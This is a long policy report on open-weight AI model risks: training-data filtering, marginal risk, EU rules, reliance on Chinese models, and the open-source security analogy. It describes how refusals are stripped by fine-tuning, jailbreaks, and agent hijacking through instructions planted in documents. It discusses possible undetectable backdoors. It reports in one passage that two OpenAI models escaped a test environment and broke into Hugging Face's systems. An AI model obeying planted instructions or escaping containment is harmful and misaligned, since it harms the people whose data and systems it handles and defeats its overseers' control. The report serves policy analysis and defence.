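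A more promising reply is that developers could build safeguards that are harder to remove, such as filtering training data, which CISA suggested for abusive images. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on knowledge of biological threats. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents related to the subject from the training data for some of them. They used a list of keywords to flag documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of those flagged. The strictest filter discarded between 8% and 9% of the documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

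O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the finished models by training them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, or word fragments. Safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few hundred steps, and often much sooner. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

Filtering a fact out of a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using that fact if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second kind of safeguard helped against this, but none of their defences held against an attacker who combined further training with supplied information. Their tests also used small models, with harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

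Results from other models are less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared it with a similar OpenAI model without that reduction and found no substantial difference in biology. Perhaps a model can still learn a subject from half the text. Filtering may also be insufficient for models trained on DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out data on dangerous pathogens, but according to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, harmful knowledge may persist inside the model, where researchers can recover it.

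For such models, some researchers have tried changing the weights so that later training restores less of the restricted knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that one such method made standard fine-tuning less effective at recovering restricted knowledge of viruses and did not change the model's initial behavior. An attacker would need more effort but could still succeed.

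Users can therefore remove refusals easily, but a gap in the model's knowledge is much harder to fill. Filtering training data suits biology best, since a developer can leave out texts about dangerous viruses without harming the model's other uses. In cybersecurity, much of the skill an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill, so filtering it out would make the model much less useful to most of its customers.

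### Whether anyone can recall the copies

Seger and colleagues wrote that a release has "no 'undo' function". A hub can delete its copy of a model, depending on its policy towards models without safeguards, but it cannot delete the copies people already have. Releasing a corrected version does not help either, because someone who is misusing a model has every reason to keep the old one, unlike LiteLLM's users, who wanted the clean release when PyPI removed the poisoned one.

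This is the least disputed of the four premises, though its practical importance is debatable. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers could work with those companies to monitor or moderate use. That might stop a casual fraudster but not a well-funded group with its own machines.

A released model can also become less dangerous with time. OpenAI can't recall the copies of GPT-2, but they are no longer a common worry. AISI treats the months between the release of a closed model and an open one of similar ability as preparation time, in which defenders can use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses. An open model released after the repairs can do less damage, but this works only for weaknesses that can be repaired. A software company can fix a security hole in a few days, while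 people remain vulnerable to a virus until there is a vaccine or treatment, and perhaps afterwards.

Permanence also helps honest users. According to AISI, one benefit of open models is that nobody can change or withdraw them once they are in use. The insurance firm can rely on its model for years without fearing that the laboratory will retire it.

A mistaken release is much more harmful when it cannot be reversed. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous after launch, its developer can restrict access, whereas the developer of an open model has to discover the danger before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes every step before release more important, but that existing tests do not yet give developers enough confidence to hold a model back.

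### How to calculate marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. In a hypothetical country with several hundred small water companies, criminals break into the companies' systems and interrupt the supply ten times a year. A laboratory called Alder wants to publish a model that can plan such attacks. Analysts expect 13 interruptions a year if criminals have the model. They also expect the water companies to use it to find their own weak points, which would prevent one interruption a year. The risk with the release is then 12 interruptions a year, the risk without it is 10, and the marginal risk is 2. If the companies used the model well enough to prevent four interruptions a year, the release would make the country safer.

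The risk "without the release" is a forecast and may differ from today's risk. Suppose a rival laboratory, Birch, plans to publish an equally capable model three months after Alder. Criminals will have such a model by then whatever Alder does, so Alder's release adds risk for only three months, or half an interruption in total. Birch can argue that its own release adds nothing, because Alder's model is already out. Both calculations are correct, even though the two releases together raise the number of interruptions from 10 to 12 a year.

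A longer series makes the problem worse. Suppose the government allows any release that adds no more than two interruptions a year. Five increasingly capable models appear, and the yearly total rises from 10 to 12, then to 13.5, 15.5, 17 and 19. No release breaks the rule, but interruptions have nearly doubled. If R₀ is the risk before the first release and R₅ the risk after the fifth, the marginal risks add up as follows:

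(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) + (R₄ − R₃) + (R₅ − R₄) = R₅ − R₀

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a rule applied only to individual steps never accounts for the total of nine.

Developers do make comparisons of this kind. One reason OpenAI gave for releasing gpt-oss was that, on most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues warned that, with this reasoning, a series of releases could gradually push open models to High capability without any clear jump, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. The baseline can rise quickly. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model in cybersecurity, with a score of 24% on the Chrome test. A month later Kimi K3 scored 32%, and the next developer can compare its model with that higher score.

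A limit on absolute risk would stop the slow rise. But if the water companies' country set the limit at 18 interruptions, the fifth laboratory would have to withhold its model while the first four models stayed in circulation. If the fifth model added almost nothing to them, honest users would lose something and the ban would prevent very little harm. Such a limit works best when a government sets it early and applies it to every developer, including foreign ones.

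### Whether the harm outweighs the benefit

Open weights let the insurance firm keep its letters private, adapt the model to its own forms and avoid depending on a single vendor. Kapoor and colleagues add that outside scientists can examine an open model and repeat each other's experiments on it, and that more people get a say in what the model should and should not do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that a group of companies including Microsoft and Meta argued in 2026 that defenders against AI-assisted attacks need capable open models too.

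These benefits are hard to weigh against the harms because they are common and mostly modest, while the harms people fear most are rare and extreme. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework offers no way to trade one against the other. The framework also can't account for misuse nobody has thought of yet.

Withholding a model may also achieve less than it seems to, since people who want to misuse it can turn to another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this trade-off and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long defenders need to turn access to a model into working protection. AISI's figure of four to seven months is the time between the releases of two comparable models, so it does not show whom withholding delays. The time a criminal needs to find a substitute could be shorter or longer, and so could the time before anyone carries out a real attack.

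Because so much is unmeasured, the disagreement is largely about who has to provide the evidence. NTIA wanted evidence of added harm before the government restricted anything. This protects benefits that people already enjoy from restrictions based on fears that may prove unfounded. Seger and colleagues wanted a rigorous risk assessment before a developer released a highly capable model, because a developer who waits for evidence of harm will get it too late to act. Their argument gets stronger as the possible harm gets worse. It is hard to apply to a model that might produce somewhat better phishing emails, but much more persuasive for one that could help a novice cause an epidemic.

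*Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, accepts that nobody can contain a model after release but rejects a simple division between open and closed. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was an early compromise between the two. A developer can also publish a model with some knowledge filtered out, or offer it as a closed service first and publish the weights once defenders have had time to prepare.

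### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not forbid anyone to publish a model's weights. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on their models. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from both duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

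A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, and may argue that the model does not pose such risks. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

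These duties apply to both open and closed models, but some fit open models poorly. A developer can guard the weights against theft only until it publishes them. It also cannot directly see what people do with the model on their own machines, so it will learn of many incidents only if someone else reports them. The duty to test before release is the most useful for open models, because the developer can still decide not to release the model.

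The threshold measures computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger. A smaller model can fall below it and still be very capable in one dangerous field, although the Commission could then designate it. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a large model's refusals for $200 uses far less than that.

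## Open-source risk as dependence on a foreign model supplier

Suppose the insurance firm is American and the laboratory that made its model is Chinese. The firm's copy is authentic, and the firm does not intend to harm anyone. The US government may still object to the model because it distrusts the laboratory or the Chinese government, which could give the laboratory orders.

In this third meaning, open-source risk is the risk that a firm or a country comes to rely on weights from a supplier it does not trust. The user is again the possible victim, as with a poisoned package, so supply-chain terms have returned to a debate that had mostly been about misuse. LiteLLM's users could go back to a clean release from the real maintainers, but a firm that distrusts a model's developer has no equivalent. Checking that its file matches the original would only confirm that the file came from that developer.

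### Four claims about a distrusted supplier

People who warn against Chinese models often run together four claims:

- The developer has hidden a deliberate backdoor in the weights.
- The model is less secure than its rivals, or politically slanted, although nobody sabotaged it.
- The developer's hosted service exposes its customers' data.
- The supplier may stop publishing models or change its terms.

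A backdoor, a slant or a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a claimant's letter is part of the model's weights, so it remains when the firm runs the model on its own machine. Disconnecting the machine from the internet would stop the model from sending anything out, but the model could still describe a doubtful claim as sound.

Data exposure depends on who runs the model. If the firm sends its letters to a service that the laboratory operates in China, the laboratory receives them, and the Chinese authorities may be able to demand them. If the firm runs the weights itself, the letters can stay in the building. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that two US House committees that investigated Chinese models in 2026 accepted that running them in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. Even without the laboratory's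 help, other software on the machine could still leak the letters, or an outsider could trick a model with internet access into sending them out.

If the supplier changes its terms, a firm that has downloaded the model's weights keeps its copy and loses only later versions, although one of those might have fixed a weakness. Customers of a closed model can lose access all at once, even when the foreign supplier is American. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. A European firm with downloaded weights could have kept using its model.

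The supply of new Chinese weights could also end. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government can stop companies from publishing weights but has not decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping called for both in a July 2026 speech.

### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China opened their investigation in April 2026. Their Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November as *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists one purpose of the investigation as finding out whether American organisations had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

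The committees studied three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, on servers in the United States. One version supports an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had spent at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

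According to committee figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading model hub, and the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese models. Price is part of their appeal, and it has moved in China's favour. In September 2025, CAISI found an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to use. When CAISI compared the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro with a similar American model in April 2026, the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven tests.

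The committees' fifth finding, on security, is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They cited research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. They also cited the hacking ability of the newest model from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, and reported that spending about $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

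That model is GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far.

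The fifth finding therefore combines two risks. Insecure code harms the company that uses the model, while attackers can use GLM-5.3's hacking ability against anyone, including companies that have never used a Chinese model. The committees also described a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Forbidding the banks to use DeepSeek would not have prevented the break-ins.

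The report makes 12 recommendations, including a group headed "Know What Is Running". The committees want a provenance standard for models and an AI bill of materials, which would list the models in a product so that buyers could trace their origins. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

Better records would be useful even to someone who is not suspicious of China. If someone had found a serious fault in Moonshot's model before its role in Cursor's product became known, Cursor's customers would have been as unaware of the danger as many Log4j users were. A list of components would show who needs to act when someone finds a problem, though not whether the model is safe.

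### The comparison with Huawei

In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report, the chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen believe AI could be worse, because people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

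Open model weights differ most from network equipment in the supplier's continuing access. A network equipment maker usually supplies updates and maintenance for years, so a carrier must keep trusting it after the purchase. Downloaded weights do not change unless the user changes them, and they need no connection to the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had not paid any. The Chinese military also values this independence. The committees found that one of its projects required models from four Chinese companies to work without an internet connection.

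An isolated model can still behave badly, and it may influence a company's work more than a radio on a tower does. If Airbnb's assistant gave slanted answers or followed a fraudulent guest's hidden instructions, the server's location would make no difference. The chairmen are also right that models are hard to trace. The insurance firm's employee got the file from a volunteer's personal account, two steps from the laboratory that trained the original.

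Estimates of how hard it would be to replace Chinese models differ. The chairmen warned that removing entrenched models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Because DoorDash is under investigation, it has a reason to play down its dependence. Even so, replacing a model means changing and retesting software, which should usually be quicker than sending engineers to thousands of radio towers.

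### How Chinese models behaved in tests

CAISI has tested several Chinese models for security and political slant. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally, so the results apply to the models, not the company's hosted service.

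In one kind of test, CAISI had the models work as agents and planted malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those using leading American models. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. This result should concern the insurance firm most, because its model reads letters from strangers.

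CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model then answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This weakness matters less to the firm because it would not make malicious requests.

The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. For DeepSeek V3.1, TechRepublic reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese. Language made a larger difference with Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model that CAISI tested in November 2025. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures are not comparable with those for DeepSeek.

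Later results make it harder to generalise about Chinese models. In July 2026 CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and hid attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. None of the publicly known attacks it tried succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to compromise than the other open-weight models, but less time than the closed American ones. A firm choosing a model to read untrusted letters would learn more from test results for the exact version than from the developer's nationality.

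In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details in a prompt affected the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the researchers worded each of 50 programming tasks in 121 ways and ran every version five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. The versions differed in details such as where the customer was based. The researchers scored the code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

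Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that, without any such details, the model wrote vulnerable code in about 19% of tests. SMEStreet's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the rate of severe flaws rose to 27.2% when the researchers told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike correctly describes this as a relative increase of almost 50%, but the absolute increase is about eight percentage points. Each variation had 250 runs, so the Tibet wording produced roughly 20 more flawed programs than expected at the usual rate. Because this is a striking example picked from 121 variations, it may also exaggerate the typical effect.

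The model refused 45% of coding requests related to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* adds that the model refused even though its written reasoning included plans for valid answers.

### Whether the tests can show intent

Neither CAISI's tests nor CrowdStrike's can show that anyone made a model insecure on purpose. They measured what the models did, and the same behaviour could have arisen unintentionally. For example, a developer in any country that spends little on training its model to resist hidden instructions will produce one that is easy to hijack.

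Developers probably intended some of the political slant. China closely regulates what AI services may say about politics, and Webster writes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. But a developer that trains a model to avoid Falun Gong may not intend it to write bad code for Tibetan factories. The bad code could be a side effect, if training a model to avoid a subject also makes it worse at tasks that mention that subject.

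The pattern CrowdStrike found would also be poorly suited to sabotage. A saboteur would want a dependable flaw in a known place. DeepSeek-R1 was moderately more likely to write flawed code for sensitive customers, but the flaws varied and an attacker would still have to find them. It often wrote vulnerable code for other customers too.

These results do not rule out a backdoor either. A well-made backdoor might respond only to a phrase that no tester has thought of, so a model that contained one could do well on every test CAISI ran. The strongest evidence of intent would probably come from outside the model, for example from training records or a witness.

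When NIST announced the DeepSeek results, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests compared only particular models, so they do not support such a broad conclusion about foreign supply. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so how officials present its work should be treated with some caution, but its favourable results for GLM-5.2 suggest that it does not just report what the government wants to hear.

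### Bans and export controls

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It compares the ban to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice in the US while Chinese cars gained ground abroad.

It also gives an example of what American defenders might lose. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to use closed Claude models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. It then used a quantized copy of GLM-5.2 published by the American company Nvidia, which helped it work out what had happened.

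The hijacking results and GLM-5.3's hacking ability are evidence of danger, so Brookings goes too far in saying that people who want restrictions offer "little to no supporting evidence" of a threat to national security. But this evidence does not make a good case for a general ban. Resistance to hijacking varies between Chinese models, and foreign attackers could use GLM-5.3 even if every American company gave it up. A ban would address a deliberate backdoor more directly, but nobody has publicly shown that a major Chinese model contains one.

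A narrower restriction is easier to defend. Tests cannot rule out a backdoor, and a fault in a weapons system or a power grid could be disastrous, so a government may reasonably refuse to take that risk in such systems. The House chairmen proposed a restriction of this kind. It would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

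Khawam argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A government can still restrict the chips that developers need for training, or access to a closed model that runs on a company's own servers. The June order to Anthropic showed that restrictions on access can take effect quickly and unintentionally affect many people.

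Access to closed American models matters because Chinese developers may be learning from them through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by banning tens of thousands of accounts and limiting what users could extract. The company said this had reduced the reasoning text available for copying by 90% to 99%, but had left legitimate customers somewhat worse off.

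Chip controls may slow Chinese start-ups down while giving them another reason to release their model weights. Webster points out that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve customers while also training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other people supply the computing power to run their models.

The Commerce Department's Entity List mainly restricts what others may export to a listed company, but it is sometimes mistaken for a ban on using the company's products. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), for example, describes listing a Chinese laboratory as a way to block American access to its technology. Zhipu was already on the list when CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and Nvidia published a copy.

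### The rules in December 2026

No general federal ban stops a private American company, such as the insurance firm, from downloading and running a Chinese open-weight model. Zhou found none in mid-October, and the further restrictions that officials and lawmakers discussed in November were still proposals. Some narrower rules cover government use. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Department of Defense to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems, and several states, including Texas and New York, barred DeepSeek from government devices in 2025.

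Two proposals would extend the restrictions on government use. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models or software built on them. Anysphere could then lose federal customers for the version of Cursor that relies on Moonshot's model. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would cover models from at least ten Chinese companies and anything substantially derived from those models by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. That would probably include Nvidia's copy of GLM-5.2.

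Congress is also considering a gentler approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Trump administration has discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb, but in mid-November it was unclear whether it would become a formal rule.

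## Does the security record of open-source software support open weights?

American officials' talk of restricting Chinese models revived an older debate about whether openness makes software safer. When anyone can read a program's source code, more people can find and fix its flaws. The programmer Eric Raymond summed up this idea, which became known as the "many eyes" argument, in the late 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Many supporters of open-weight models expect the same of AI. If they are right, the insurance firm is safer with a model that thousands of strangers can examine than with one that only its developer can examine.

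### The open letter of July 2026

The most prominent recent statement of this argument is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). The signatories write that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

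The signatories also concede that once a developer releases weights, it can no longer control them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, because defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models.

The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", points out that two signatories, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, had led the creation of a third, a lobbying group. It also notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the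 only leading laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Microsoft stopped adding names after more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

The long list of signatories shows how widely the industry shares this view, but many of them have a stake in it. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Hugging Face distributes the models. Anthropic has an opposing stake because it sells closed models.

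The security record of open-source software supports open weights only if four conditions hold for models as well as code. Outsiders must be able to inspect a model, enough of them must do so, they must be able to contribute repairs, and defenders must gain more from the release than attackers do.

### Reading code and testing weights

Source code lets a reader work out what a program will do with untested inputs. It also helps explain odd behaviour. When Andres Freund noticed that remote logins had become slow, he could trace the delay to xz Utils and find the backdoor.

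Unlike source code, a file of weights does not show how the model works. The signatories describe open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run", but Huxiu argues that the comparison with software does not hold for "inspect". People can test a model without being able to read it, so the claim that transparency makes models safe is really a claim that testing makes them safe.

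Testing is still valuable. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* says that anyone can examine and benchmark open weights, including American security researchers and government evaluators. CAISI, for example, evaluated DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A tester who has the weights can keep one version fixed, study the model's internal activity and run as many tests as the hardware allows without asking the developer. The developer of a closed model can change it or end the tester's access.

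However, CAISI tested closed American models in the same studies, so testers can learn a good deal without the weights. Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, so they can miss a backdoor.

Someone who finds a security bug in open-source code can often get quite far in working out what caused it and how to prevent it. It is harder to find out why a model misbehaves. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), an essay for the law and security site Lawfare, gives the harmless example of a language model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. Someone who has the weights but not the data can only guess at the cause.

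Nobel and colleagues accept part of the comparison with software. They agree that open weights let people around the world look for weaknesses and publish what they find, while a closed developer relies on fewer testers of its own, who often keep their results private. They doubt only that this scrutiny goes as deep as it does for code.

### Heartbleed and the missing reviewers

Open-source code still needs people to check it for mistakes. OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In 2011 a graduate student volunteering on the project made a mistake in a feature that checks whether a connection is still open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker who overstated it got back the message along with whatever came next in the server's memory,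 which could include passwords and encryption keys.

The flaw became known as Heartbleed. According to *The Heartbleed Bug*, a site set up by the security company Codenomicon, OpenSSL released the faulty version on 14 March 2012 and a corrected one on 7 April 2014. Anyone could have read the faulty code for more than two years. Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, wrote that the mistake should have been obvious in retrospect. Thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free, but none took the time to review the code after its release. The flaw affected half a million websites. An attack left no trace in a server's logs, so nobody knows how often criminals or spies used the flaw.

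OpenSSL was neglected partly because it received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks of the announcement, the Linux Foundation set up a multimillion-dollar fund for important open-source projects, with contributions from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

Heartbleed does not show that closed software is safer, because a closed library could have contained the same mistake for longer, with fewer people in a position to notice. But openness may not be the only reason the flaw was found. Two teams, one at Google and one at Codenomicon, found it independently within about two weeks of each other. Codenomicon's engineers found it while improving an automated testing tool, and such tools can also find flaws in closed programs. Heartbleed does show that making code public is not enough to attract reviewers.

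People who examine models also concentrate on a few famous ones. AISI, CAISI, CrowdStrike and Anthropic have all published tests of leading Chinese models, but most models on Hugging Face can't have received nearly as much attention. The insurance firm's four-bit copy may never have been tested by anyone except the volunteer who made it.

AI may ease the shortage of reviewers for code, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to find faults in a model by reading its weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* reports that Anthropic's closed model Mythos found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website.

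### Sending a repair back

Finding flaws so quickly creates another problem, because people still have to fix them. Anthropic found that open-source maintainers had become a major bottleneck. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes maintainers as under more stress than ever, partly because of a growing number of security reports, many written by AI.

Software at least has an established route for repairs. In a pull request, an outsider proposes a change to the code. The maintainers can read it, test it and include it in the next release, so that every user benefits. Intel and AMD regularly improve Linux this way so it works well with their chips. Outsiders who are unhappy with a project can also start a fork, a separate project that begins with the same code. After Heartbleed, developers of the OpenBSD operating system forked OpenSSL and removed more than 90,000 lines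 of code in the first week.

Nobel and colleagues argue that open weights allow neither pull requests nor true forks. They start from the standard definition of open-source software, which requires source code to be in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. They argue that weights without training data fail this test. Training compresses the data and loses information, so nobody can recover the data from the weights, just as nobody can reliably work out a cake's full recipe by taking it apart.

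Someone who has only the weights can fine-tune the model, but cannot remove harmful material from the original data and retrain it, or rebuild it with a different architecture. An outsider also cannot confidently offer the developer an improvement, because the change's other effects are hard to predict. If the insurance firm found a deep fault in its model, it might have to ask the developer for help, much as it would with a closed product.

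Nobel and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.2 as their example. Its licence also broke other parts of the definition, for instance by excluding companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta could have fixed most of these violations by editing the licence, but it would have had to release far more material to meet the source code rule.

The claim about the preferred form is disputable. As the Open Source Initiative argued in defending its AI definition, people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. A laboratory that wants its finished model to write more politely will normally start from the weights too. Nobel and colleagues also call what outsiders can do with weights "tinkering", which now looks too dismissive, since Anysphere built Cursor's main model on one from Moonshot.

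Their point about sending repairs back is stronger. A maintainer can read a ten-line correction to OpenSSL and see what it changes. A fine-tune that teaches a model to ignore instructions hidden in letters may alter billions of numbers, and the laboratory would have to test the whole model again to find out what else had changed. The laboratory might do better to ask for the outsider's training examples and use them in its next model. That would be a real contribution, but it would not fix the copies and fine-tunes already in use.

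### What a fully open model changes

Suppose the insurance firm chooses OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle. The institute publishes the final weights along with the training data, the training code and checkpoints from different stages of training.

This answers much of the Lawfare objection. A researcher who wonders why the model often uses a certain word can search the training text for it. A university could remove a suspect group of documents, retrain the model and publish a true fork. It could also propose the same change to the institute, whose staff could read it much as they would a change to a program.

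Testing the change would cost far more than it does for ordinary software. A programmer can often rebuild a program in minutes, while training a large language model takes many expensive chips and often weeks. The university could save money by starting from one of the intermediate checkpoints, but the model might already have learned what the university wanted to remove by that point in training.

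The amount of material also makes review difficult. OpenSSL had about 500,000 lines of code, and reviewers missed a serious bug for two years. OLMo's training data runs to trillions of words and word fragments, so people can search it but can't read it all. Its finished weights are no easier to read than any other model's.

OLMo is therefore closer to open-source software than most open-weight models are, but it is still not equivalent. The letter's signatories ask the government to invest in shared datasets, which would help developers build more models like OLMo. But their safety argument applies to any model with downloadable weights, including those whose developers keep the training data secret.

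Publishing everything does not prevent misuse either. Nobel and colleagues suggest it could make misuse somewhat easier, because the obstacles that stop honest outsiders from rebuilding an open-weight model also hinder malicious ones.

### Security tools as a precedent

OpenSSL is a poor guide to whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release, because its purpose is to protect people. Tools for finding and exploiting weaknesses are a closer comparison to open weights, and CISA drew that comparison in 2024. Security specialists had argued for decades about whether to publish tools that could help both attackers and defenders. According to CISA, the general consensus was that the benefits to defenders outweigh the harm, since attackers will often get such tools anyway.

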